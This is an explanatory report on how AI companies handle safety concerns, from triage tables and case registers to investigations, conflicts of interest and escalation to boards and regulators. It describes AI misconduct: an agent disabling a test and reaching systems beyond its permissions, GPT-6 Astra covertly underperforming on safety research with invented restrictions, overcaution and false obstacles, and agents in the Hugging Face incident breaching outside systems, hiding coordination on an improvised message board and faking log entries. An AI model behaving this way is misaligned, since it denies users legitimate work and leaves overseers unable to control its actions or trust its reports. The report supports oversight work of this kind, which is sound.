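After someone reports a concern, somebody has to decide which procedure applies. OpenAI's 2024 policy already separated misconduct, which the company investigated, from objections to business or policy decisions, including research plans and product launches. Those objections went to the teams responsible for the subject. An engineer who thought a launch was unsafe could therefore be referred back to the people who had planned it.

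The January 2026 policy creates a separate review for AI safety concerns, run by Compliance. AIWI had complained that the old policy's scope was confusing, and it welcomed the change as a partial answer. The table compares the new procedures.

| Step | Staff misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break the law or company policy? | Are the right people deciding, with sufficient information? |
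| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No stated deadline |
| Assignment | To an investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | To Compliance, working with subject experts |
| Fact-finding | Documents and interviews | Enough review to understand the issue; not a formal investigation |
| Update | Within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances | No stated deadline |
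| Closure | OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter, and the outcome as far as it can | Compliance tells the reporter when the review has ended |
| Later check | Possible contact 30 to 45 days after closure, for retaliation and some other concerns | None stated |

The deadlines for misconduct reports are an improvement on November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* gave all eight companies it assessed a zero for written acknowledgement within seven days. But OpenAI's 30-day limit applies to giving an update, and the company sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

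Separate procedures make sense for two reasons. OpenAI notes that people can disagree about AI safety in good faith, and that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. People may also speak more freely in a review where nobody is accused. If every doubt about a launch put somebody's job at risk, engineers would hesitate to raise them and their colleagues would answer through lawyers.

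The main objection to OpenAI's safety review is that it examines how people made a decision and need not settle whether the decision was right. Compliance can end the review after finding that the decision had "appropriate stakeholder involvement", so a decision by well-informed senior people to release a dangerous model would pass. AIWI also points out that the policy gives reporters no way to appeal the outcome, and that it is unclear whether the subject experts come from inside or outside the company.

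OpenAI's line between misconduct and safety concerns is also arguably unclear for careless breaches of safety rules. Its 2024 examples of misconduct included any violation of company policy on the safe development, testing or use of AI. In the 2026 version, the equivalent example covers only intentional violations of such policies, along with breaches of the law. Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for managing severe risks, is listed as an example of a safety concern. But the general definition of misconduct still includes breaches of company policy.

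That ambiguity matters in the engineer's case because a deliberate omission by the lead would need an investigation, while a careless one might count only as a safety concern. Nobody can tell which it was without investigating. In Australia, by contrast, research misconduct can be reckless or negligent as well as intentional.

A company can avoid most of these difficulties while keeping separate procedures. It can send any possible breach of a safety rule for assessment as misconduct, whatever the apparent motive, and open a safety review at the same time. It can also let the technical reviewer say that a decision was wrong, and give the review a deadline. The deadline matters because a concern about a launch can be useless a week after the launch, whereas a complaint about false expenses can usually wait.

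### A triage table

Triage means sorting reports by kind, urgency and seriousness and sending each to the right handler. Some companies leave part of this sorting to employees. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, last updated in July 2026, describes an emergency alerting system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. This arrangement works well when employees know what kind of problem they have. The engineer's concern involves an internal agent, a misleading summary and perhaps a disagreement, so the engineer might choose any of these channels or none.

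OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a separate procedure for critical safety incidents, with stages for triage, response and external reporting. Staff should not have to decide whether an event is serious enough for this procedure. The local officer who hears the concern can decide only whether someone needs to act immediately. The central office, with technical help, does the rest of the sorting.

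The NHMRC's guide lists useful factors for judging seriousness, including how far the conduct departed from accepted practice, whom it affected, whether the person had done it before, and whether the institution's own failures contributed. These factors are meant for use after a breach has been found. At triage nobody has proved anything, so the officer has to judge how serious the matter would be if it were true.

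The officer should consider reversibility separately from seriousness, because equally serious problems can leave very different amounts of time to act. A company can restore a disabled test in minutes, but it cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. The company should examine even a weak report before it takes a step it can't undo.

The weeks before the Hugging Face breach show why the default matters. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation using a software package server as an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the breach, because the agents found a new route after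 OpenAI rebuilt the server, but it would have given people more time to understand the activity.

OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe automated alerts. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing an evaluation wastes some computing time and annoys researchers, but letting it continue can do much more harm. In August, OpenAI was also developing severity levels for model misbehaviour, which it planned to apply to problems that employees notice as well as to automated alerts.

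The table below extends this approach to a network of local officers. The 30-minute pause and two-day acknowledgement follow OpenAI's. The other deadlines are suggestions that a company should adjust, and shorter legal deadlines override them.

| Kind of concern | Urgency | Seriousness if true | Reversibility | Handler | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model evades control, deceives its developer or enters outside systems without permission | Immediate | Very high | Often impossible to undo | Incident team | Call at once; pause the model within 30 minutes unless the alarm is clearly false |
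| A model breaks its instructions, with no sign of harm outside its own project | Same day | Medium to high | Usually easy to undo before launch | Incident team | Save logs and cut permissions that day; explain the cause before launch |
| A person is stealing model weights or destroying evidence | Immediate | Very high | Usually impossible to undo | Security and the central office | Act at once |
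| Possible staff misconduct that affects a coming launch | One working day | High | Easy to correct until launch | Assessor from outside the team | Assess within three working days, or before launch if the launch depends on the answer |
| Possible staff misconduct with no launch or similar event pending | Normal | Varies | Usually possible to correct | Assessor | Acknowledge within two working days; assess within ten |
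| Safety disagreement about a decision that has not taken effect | Set by the date of the decision | Varies | Easy to change until then | Independent technical reviewer | Give an answer with reasons before the decision takes effect |
| Safety disagreement about an existing decision | Normal | Varies | Depends on the decision | Independent technical reviewer | Give an answer with reasons within 30 days |
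| Retaliation | One working day | High | Harder to undo as time passes | Central office, with HR staff from outside the manager's department | Contact the person within one working day |
| Too vague to sort | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Adviser, with an assessor on call | Hold a second conversation within two working days |

A report that fits several rows gets a handler for each, and the central office moves it to a more urgent row when new facts justify this. The last row stops officers from closing a report because they cannot classify it. Officers can have trivial slips corrected on the spot, as Australian institutions do with clerical errors, but they should still record them. Repeated small breaches can amount to a serious one, and nobody will notice the repetition if each officer fixes one without recording it.

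### The engineer's case

By late morning on Monday, the officer knows enough to split the engineer's concern into parts. One part is that the agent broke its instructions. Nothing so far suggests harm outside the project, so this part belongs in the table's second row. The officer calls the incident team and gives them the agent's name, the identifier of the change and the time, but not the engineer's name.

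The incident team saves the logs first, because restoring the test could overwrite traces of how the agent disabled it. It then removes the agent's permission to change tests, restores the test and looks for other tests the agent has disabled. If the team finds in the logs that the agent also entered live customer systems without permission, it treats the case as an emergency and stops the agent altogether.

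The incident team will probably have to speak to the lead, who knows how the agent works. The team does not have to say how it learned about the problem, though the lead may still guess.

The launch reviewers need to know by Friday that the permission test failed and that an agent switched it off. The incident team can report this as a fact about the release, without commenting on the lead's summary. The correction protects customers. It also gives the engineer time to think, because the safety of the launch no longer depends on accusing the lead.

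On Wednesday, the engineer decides to report the summary. The central office opens a conduct case with its own number and appoints an assessor who has no part in the launch. The assessor considers whether leaving out the disabled test would breach the launch rules, and whether there is enough evidence to justify an investigation. If there is one, the investigator will determine whether the lead was careless or dishonest. The assessor can take the full three days because the launch review already has the missing information.

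The lead may meanwhile tell the incident team that the test has given false alarms for months. If the lead wants to launch without it, a technical reviewer has to decide before Friday whether the test matters. Even if the reviewer agrees that the test is useless, the lead may still have been wrong not to tell the launch review that the test was off. The central office should close each part of the concern separately and tell the engineer about each outcome as far as privacy allows.

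### Why officers need a shared case register

The incident team and the assessor now have separate files on the same events, so the assessor may not know that the incident team has saved the logs. A case register links the two files and lets the central office see when a deadline is about to pass.

Its other main use is to bring together reports from people who don't know about each other. Suppose a company has 25 officers, and two employees in different teams notice the same agent disabling tests. If each employee picks an officer at random, there is a 24 in 25 chance (96%) that they pick different ones, and each officer hears about what looks like an isolated oddity.

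Seven people would have to report the same problem before it was more likely than not that any one officer had heard about it twice. With only ten officers, the chance that two employees reach the same one rises to 10%, and the number of people needed falls to five. In practice, employees tend to choose a nearby officer, so people in different teams are even less likely to reach the same one.

OpenAI had a similar problem before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents accessing the internet without permission. When the server failed in early July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They had the server rebuilt, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI now says it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

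With a shared register, the July responders could have searched for the server's name and found the May observation. But the May team would have had to enter what it saw, and the responders would still have had to realise why it mattered. Companies should therefore record strange model behaviour even when nobody wants to complain about it, and connect the register to the incident team's log.

An entry can be short, but it needs a case number, the date, the kind of concern, the system involved, the handler, the next deadline and links to related cases. Officers should choose the system and the behaviour from fixed lists, because a search will not match "the bot skipped a check" with "agent disabled permission test". The entry should also show whether the person who raised the concern saw the event or heard about it from someone else, so that five people repeating one rumour are not mistaken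 for five incidents.

Concerns that have not become reports are harder to include. An adviser can enter the month and the general kind of concern without breaking a confidence, but in a small team, naming the system might identify the person who raised the concern. The adviser should name it only if that person agrees. The central office will miss some patterns as a result, which is one drawback of giving people somewhere private to talk.

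Leaking the names of reporters and accused people would also be dangerous, so those names belong in a separate file with tighter access. Local officers can add entries and see their own cases, while a few people in the central office can search all cases. The system should log every search. If a report concerns someone in the central office, a person outside that office must hold the entry so that the accused can't look it up.

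AI companies have disclosed little about how they keep such records. In its November 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute looked for a secure case-management system with an audit trail and defined retention periods. Meta scored 5 out of 10, and the other seven companies scored zero. A zero may mean only that a company had disclosed nothing, and OpenAI has since published a policy under which Compliance tracks each concern. All eight companies scored zero for a policy on keeping and deleting data. The institute says records are typically kept for five to seven years. An AI company may want to keep technical details of model misbehaviour for longer, since a later model may repeat it, but it can delete cleared people's names much sooner.

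## Investigating a case and keeping interested people out of it

The assessor in the engineer's case finishes the following Monday and decides that the case needs an investigation. Leaving out a disabled test would breach the launch rules, and the logs show that the lead opened the page with the failed result before writing the summary. The central office has to appoint someone who can find out what the lead knew and who has nothing to gain or lose from the answer.

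### The steps of an investigation

An investigation starts with a written scope. Under the NHMRC's guide, institutions prepare a clear statement of the allegations and terms of reference before the investigators begin. In the engineer's case, the scope could cover whether the lead left the disabled test out of the summary, what the lead knew about it at the time, and what the lead thought the launch rules required. It would not cover whether the test was any good, because the technical reviewer judges that.

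The investigator may then discover that the lead left failed tests out of two earlier summaries. An Australian panel has to ask the Designated Officer to widen the scope before it can add such a discovery to the case, and the accused person must hear about the change and get a chance to answer the new material. In a company, the central office could decide whether to widen the scope. Without such a rule, an inquiry into one summary can grow into a search through all the lead's past work.

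The investigator secures the evidence before the lead hears about the investigation. The evidence includes the summary's edit history, the record of who opened the test page and the messages about the launch. An inventory records where each item came from, who copied it and when. The edit history is better evidence than a screenshot from the engineer because a screenshot shows only one moment. The NHMRC's guide also suggests considering expert advice on how to collect and store evidence. An AI company will often need this advice for agent logs.

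The investigator then interviews the engineer, the launch reviewers who received the summary, and the lead, usually in that order so that the lead can be asked about everything the others said. Under the Australian guide, witnesses are told in advance how the interview will run, whether it will be recorded and whether they can bring a support person. The support person helps them through the interview but normally doesn't argue their case. Nobody has an automatic right to a lawyer. The panel decides case by case whether to allow one, because lawyers can add months and expense and make the process too formal.

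The investigator will learn more by asking the lead "How did you put the summary together?" than by asking "Why did you hide the test?", which assumes the lead hid it.

Before making any finding, the investigator gives the lead the allegations, the relevant evidence and time to reply. The lead might produce a message sent to the launch coordinator the day before the summary, saying that the permission test was off. The summary would still be wrong, but it would be much harder to believe that the lead was trying to hide this. If the lead refuses to take part, the investigation continues without them.

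The findings should answer the questions in the scope one at a time. For example, the investigator might conclude that the lead probably knew the test was off, but that the evidence does not show why the summary omitted it. The company should accept "we could not establish this" as a finding, because an investigator who feels obliged to explain everything may guess at a motive.

Closing the case takes more than a decision about discipline. Even if the lead admits everything on the first day, the company may still need to find out whether anyone else was involved and which records need correcting. The case doesn't end if the lead resigns either, since the NHMRC's guide says an institution must still deal with a complaint after the accused person leaves. If the allegation had no basis, the institution must make any necessary effort to restore the person's reputation. OpenAI also considers at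 this stage whether to improve its policies and processes. In the engineer's case, the launch summary may need a required field for disabled tests.

### When the subject is an AI system

An investigator can ask the agent why it disabled the test, but should not treat the answer as testimony. The agent may have no memory of the session, in which case its answer is new text written to fit the question. The company's records from the time are better evidence.

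That record should include the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, every command it ran and every result it received. The incident team also needs to save the exact version of the model, because a company can update a model without changing its name, and a later version may behave differently. The team needs a copy of the code as the agent left it and a record of the settings, including how much randomness the model used, how long it could reason, which tools and permissions it had, and which monitors were running.

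With all this, the team can try to reproduce the behaviour in a sealed environment with no connection to customer systems. A single rerun proves little because the same model can act differently each time. If the agent disables the test in 10 of 50 runs, the team knows the behaviour is common under those conditions. If it never does so in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence), and the team still has the original log of it happening once.

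The team can then change one condition at a time. It might remove the instruction to get the release through its checks, or add a sentence that forbids changing tests. If the behaviour disappears, the team has evidence about the cause that it could not have got from reading the log.

### How OpenAI investigated a model that underperformed

OpenAI used this kind of comparison in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report it published on 4 November 2026. The investigation began after researchers noticed and complained that, on safety work, the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, added unnecessary preparatory steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes much of the report.

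OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from IT之家. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models had made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly with a different model.

The company's automated monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misalignment, and in most of them Astra's written reasoning showed no obvious decision to do worse work. The researchers noticed because they knew how long the work should take. A local officer might dismiss a complaint like theirs as ordinary grumbling about a bad tool, so there is good reason to record it even if it sounds minor.

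OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically the same, but the names, comments and documentation presented one version as safety research and the other as research into making models more capable. OpenAI graded the results against a checklist that the model could not see. It also searched records of its employees using Astra for everyday coding.

| Measure | Safety research | Capabilities research |
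|---|---|---|
| Graded items completed in the matched tasks | About 10% | About 16% |
| Employee requests in which Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Reasoning records that expressed ethical doubt | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Open refusals | 1.63% | 0.56% |

The gap of six percentage points in the matched tasks means that Astra completed about 40% fewer items when the work looked like safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap, so it is unlikely that the safety versions were simply harder.

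OpenAI then removed groups of runs to look for an explanation for the gap. Without the runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap was still 5 points. It was 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed the runs in which Astra's reasoning showed that it had decided to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. The results suggest that Astra was overcautious about work that resembled something harmful, such as training a model to evade monitors, but they do not explain why it failed to refuse openly.

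OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the gap. It grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. One automated grader gave relatively favourable scores to quiet underperformance, and one set of training data made Astra more likely to invent restrictions on its permissions. OpenAI could not show that either was responsible. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

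The employee records also suggest that a single user could easily miss the problem. At a rate of 0.25%, Astra would explicitly decide to withhold help in about one in 400 safety requests. OpenAI treats that rate as a possible lower bound because most of the gap in the matched tasks remained even when the reasoning showed no such decision. A researcher who suspects a problem may have only one odd session to show an officer, but a company needs many sessions to tell whether it is part of a pattern.

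### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

The behaviour in the summer's other major case, the Hugging Face breach, was much more dramatic, and the evidence was much harder to handle. OpenAI says the models also compromised some of the company's own research systems.

OpenAI led the main inquiry itself and hired outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI said its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

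It also invited in two research organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, METR and Redwood Research. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their access in unusual detail. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and they estimated that this use was worth about $400,000.

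OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the evaluation itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation.

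The investigators could request data and question staff, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented the investigators from trying to reproduce the behaviour on the model most responsible for it. A company could keep a sealed copy for supervised tests, though these would require extra security.

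The investigators' first visit was supposed to be their only one. They began with about 80 transcripts, or records of individual agents' work, and received about 200 more after asking for broader data. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find gaps, the investigators took a random sample of the messages agents had sent each other and checked whether the transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. Most of the agents that wrote the messages about the attack were missing. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

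OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators could trace 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They estimate that they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They also discovered from the larger set that agents had faked some entries in their own records, which the investigators had missed on their earlier visits.

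Any investigator can use this check. In the engineer's case, the investigator could pick twenty launch messages at random from the reviewers' inboxes and see whether the material collected from the lead's account contains them all. If several are missing, either the search was too narrow or someone deleted them.

Few human cases present the problem of faked entries. In at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, an agent had tampered with the recorded result of a command. The cases that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an agent's log may still show that a command ran when it did not. Agents also edited log files that they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism. A company should therefore keep at least one record that its agents cannot write to, and compare it with the others.

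OpenAI also lost evidence when it rebuilt the failed server on 6 July, which erased the messages that agents had left there. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. If a danger is too great for a team to copy everything before acting, cutting the agent's network access will often stop the harm without destroying the record.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One of their summaries left out the fact that an agent's action was plainly deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but they were not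 confident that they would have noticed one.

It would be safer to analyse a model's conduct with a different developer's model and have people read a random sample of the original records. But that could mean giving a competitor's system some of the company's most sensitive records, so an AI company may have to use another of its own models instead.

OpenAI could also remove any information from the published report that was not already public, except for the scope and terms of the investigators' work. It allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators could still tell readers whether the cuts mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the report.

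### Asking which people knew

None of the seven questions concerned OpenAI's staff, so the outside investigators could explain how agents found one another without establishing which employees had seen them do it. OpenAI examined that part itself.

As in the engineer's case, questions about people should go in a separate file, although both inquiries can use the same preserved logs. The incident team should tell people before interviewing them whether a disciplinary investigator could read what they say.

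For each person, the investigator needs to establish what they saw, when they saw it, what they understood it to mean and whom they told. Someone may have received an email without reading it, or read it without grasping its importance. At OpenAI, the people who knew about the message board in May were not the leaders who handled the server failure in July, and a finding that "the company knew" would have hidden that difference.

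The engineer's case raises similar questions. Who gave the agent permission to change tests? Had anyone else seen it disable one? Did the lead know that an agent had switched the test off, or only that the test was no longer failing? The answers may show that one person broke a rule, or that several people each assumed somebody else was checking.

Decisions made long before an incident can also cause a model's behaviour. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The people who designed such training often understand it best, so an investigation needs their evidence, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the training was at fault.

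### Conflicts of interest and what to do about them

OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but its policy does not define the term. Under the Australian rules, which are clearer, panel members disclose their interests at the first meeting. A member must withdraw (recusal) if the panel cannot manage their interest, even if the interest would only appear to affect their judgement.

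Recusal is worth little unless it is complete. The recused officer should lose access to the file, stop discussing the case and have no say in who takes over. The central office should record the recusal in the case register so that nobody returns the case to that officer by mistake.

The table lists five conflicts that an AI company should expect.

| Conflict | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's own manager is the accused | Recusal, with an officer from another unit taking over | The new officer needs time to learn the context, and the change may alert the manager |
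| The officer worked on the model | An officer from another unit, who can question the first one as a witness | Slower technical work, especially if only a few people understand the model |
| The officer holds company shares | Disclosure in every case; an outside investigator if the outcome could affect the company's value | Fees, security clearance and several weeks' delay |
| An executive receives reports about a policy he or she runs | A substitute recipient, named in advance, who does not report to that executive | The substitute knows the policy less well and may still be a close colleague |
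| Company lawyers, who act for the company, run the investigation | An outside investigator who reports to a board committee | High fees, and the company still chooses and pays the investigator |

The first conflict is easy to recognise but awkward to handle. If the officer on the lead's team suddenly hands over a case and refuses to say why, the lead may guess who it is about. Officers should therefore pass cases to one another fairly often, for ordinary reasons such as workload, so that a handover reveals little.

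An officer who worked on the model may not notice a conflict of interest. For example, an engineer who helped design the agent's permissions may believe they were reasonable and look for the fault elsewhere. The company still needs that engineer's knowledge, so it can have the engineer explain the permissions to the investigator on the record and leave the conclusions to someone else. When nobody outside the project understands the system, the investigator can question two insiders separately and compare their answers.

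If most employees own shares in the company, recusal does not remove the financial conflict of interest, because the replacement will probably own shares too. An officer with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000 on paper if a delayed launch lowered the company's value by 1%. A complaint about one summary is unlikely to affect the company's value that much, so disclosing the shares is probably enough. An allegation that the company released a dangerous model might well do so. An outside law firm or technical expert with no stake in the company is then a better choice than another employee who owns shares, even though an outsider will need longer to understand the evidence.

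Conflicts of interest among executives who run the policy in question are easiest to fix before a case arises. Anthropic's current framework partly does this through its choice of recipients. AIWI could not find a separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders in OpenAI's January policy, although the Future of Life Institute credits the company with a separate channel. The policy should name the substitute for a conflicted executive, because staff cannot rely on someone they have never heard of.

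Company lawyers are useful in an investigation because they know what the law requires and how to protect evidence, but their client is the company. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that such lawyers must act in the company's best interest and have no obligation to pass complaints to the government. AIWI also points out that OpenAI's policy does not rule out claiming that discussions of a report are covered by legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret. If the engineer later sued for retaliation, the company might use privilege to withhold records of how it handled the complaint. A company lawyer should begin any interview by telling the engineer whom the lawyer represents.

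Outside investigators also have interests, since they may want the company to hire them again or keep giving them access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing this pressure lets readers take it into account, and any outside investigator could do the same.

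Good terms can reduce the pressure. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) mainly discuss standing arrangements with outside evaluators, but much of their advice also suits a single investigation. They recommend that the company agree on access with the evaluators before work begins, give reasons when it refuses a request, and have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any removal affects the conclusions. OpenAI's agreement with the METR and Redwood team largely met the last of these conditions, but gave the company a much broader right to redact.

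### Tirole's model of collusion

The economist Jean Tirole explained in 1986 why a supervisor might keep quiet about a subordinate even when nobody has threatened either of them. His paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker's output depends on effort and on how easy the conditions are, but the owner sees only the output. If conditions are easy, the worker wants the owner to think they are hard, so that the worker can do less for the same pay.

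The owner hires the supervisor to find out the true conditions. Sometimes the supervisor obtains proof, and sometimes he or she learns nothing. The supervisor cannot forge proof but can hide it by claiming to have found nothing. This gives the worker a reason to offer the supervisor something in return for silence.

In its simplest form, collusion pays when

**G > R**

where *G* is what the subordinate gains from the supervisor's silence and *R* is what the supervisor receives for reporting. In that case, the subordinate can offer a favour worth more than *R* but less than *G*, which leaves both of them better off.

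The engineer's lead, for example, might lose $30,000 in bonus and promotion prospects if a local officer reports the misleading summary. The officer would get credit for reporting, worth perhaps $5,000 in a performance review. If the lead offers a favour worth $15,000 in exchange for silence, such as support for the officer's own promotion, the officer is $10,000 better off than by reporting, and the lead is $15,000 better off. The company is then paying for an officer who doesn't tell it about the summary.

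In Tirole's model, the owner can prevent such a deal by making the reward for reporting at least as large as the subordinate's gain from silence. In the example, the officer would have to receive $30,000. The owner can also reduce what the subordinate stands to lose, for instance by making less of the lead's bonus depend on one launch. The model shows why an officer whose career depends on the team lead is a poor choice to handle a case about that lead.

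A large reward for reporting would be risky in a real company because a local officer can exaggerate, leave out an innocent explanation or describe a careless mistake as concealment. Tirole's model rules out false accusations by assuming that the supervisor cannot invent evidence. An officer who earned $30,000 for every substantiated case would have a strong reason to distort the facts, and colleagues would soon stop confiding in that officer.

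The model also leaves out the engineer, who can go to the central office if the officer does nothing. In the model, only the supervisor can bring the owner proof. Suppose there is an even chance that the truth comes out through the engineer, and that an officer caught hiding a report loses $20,000. The officer's silence is then worth only $15,000 to the lead, who will lose the $30,000 anyway half the time. The officer would need a favour worth at least $15,000 to make up for the lost $5,000 reward and an expected penalty of $10,000, so a deal would leave no gain for the two to share. On these invented figures, a bypass route and a case register prevent the deal without paying the officer a bounty.

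Tirole's model also treats silence as a trade between self-interested people. But officers may keep quiet without receiving any favour, because they like the lead, want to avoid an argument or hold shares that will rise if the launch goes ahead. Others will report a friend despite serious harm to themselves because they think it is right. The formula cannot predict which officers will do either, so the company still has to ask about friendships and past disputes when it appoints them.

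For an AI company, though, the model's most doubtful assumption is that the owner always wants to know the truth. The executives who stand in for the owner may want the launch as much as the lead does. In that case, raising the officer's reward will not help, because those executives decide whether the officer gets it.

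## Escalating a report to executives, the board and outside bodies

An investigator can establish that the lead left a disabled test out of a launch summary, but only someone more senior can postpone the launch. If that person refuses, staff and local officers need a way to take the report higher and to know in advance what each level can order.

### Who can order what

A report can go from the local officer up through five levels: the central office, an executive accountable for safety, an internal safety committee, a committee of the board and a regulator. The more senior bodies do not reliably have greater powers.

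OpenAI's Compliance team can escalate a safety concern, but the company's reporting policy does not give the team power to stop a launch. OpenAI may also notify its Audit Committee of misconduct allegations that are serious enough.

Compliance can escalate reports to bodies including the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them. Leadership could therefore reject the safeguards an engineer wants even if the engineer had convinced the whole group.

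The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, reports that the committee can require safeguards and halt model releases. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety questions.

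The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has published little about when or why the committee intervened, so outsiders cannot tell whether a staff concern ever prompted it to act.

The committee depends heavily on management for information. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee, the company said its leadership would brief members on safety evaluations for major releases. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. As of September, all the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about OpenAI's earlier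 containment failures before the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can act on the reports that employees send. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes one case in which management needs further approval. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the risk from competitors' models, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Management writes that report, so the Trust's power to approve it does not give employees a way to reach the Trust's members.

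Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, also dropped the language that implied Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. A director who agrees with an engineer's warning can no longer cite that language when arguing for a pause.

Staff can go to a regulator without first escalating a report inside the company, and OpenAI's policy refers them to the California Attorney General's hotline. A regulator can demand records and seek penalties, but will rarely be able to decide within days whether a launch should go ahead.

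| Level | Example | What it can order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central office | OpenAI's Compliance team | A review of the concern, or its transfer to a higher level | No stated power to stop a launch |
| Accountable executive | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Can approve or refuse relevant development and deployment decisions | May have approved the decision in question |
| Internal safety committee | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing directly; it recommends safeguards | Leadership can reject its advice |
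| Board committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safeguards, and a delay or halt to a release | Part-time members who rely on management for information |
| Board and trust | Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can refuse to approve certain risk reports | The Trust's approval applies only in special cases |
| Regulator | California's Attorney General | Can demand records and seek penalties under SB 53 | Slow, and far from the technical details |

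### When a report should move up

Charnock and colleagues point out that it is hard to define when a concern is serious or unresolved enough to go to the board, and they leave the criteria open. But if a company leaves this entirely to judgement, an executive can always decide to wait longer. Written triggers reduce that discretion. A report should move up when it is serious enough, when a deadline has passed, or when the person who made it disputes the outcome.

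If the incident team finds on Monday afternoon that the engineer's agent did enter live customer systems, the central office should tell the accountable executive, the safety committee and the chair of the board committee at the same time. The finding is serious, and waiting for each level to inform the next could take days.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the CRITIC system, which the US government has used since 1959 to escalate urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In the system's first year, the time it took for critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979, any government official could write a warning, and the National Security Agency sent it to every recipient at once. The State Department still holds drills that aim to deliver a message within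 ten minutes.

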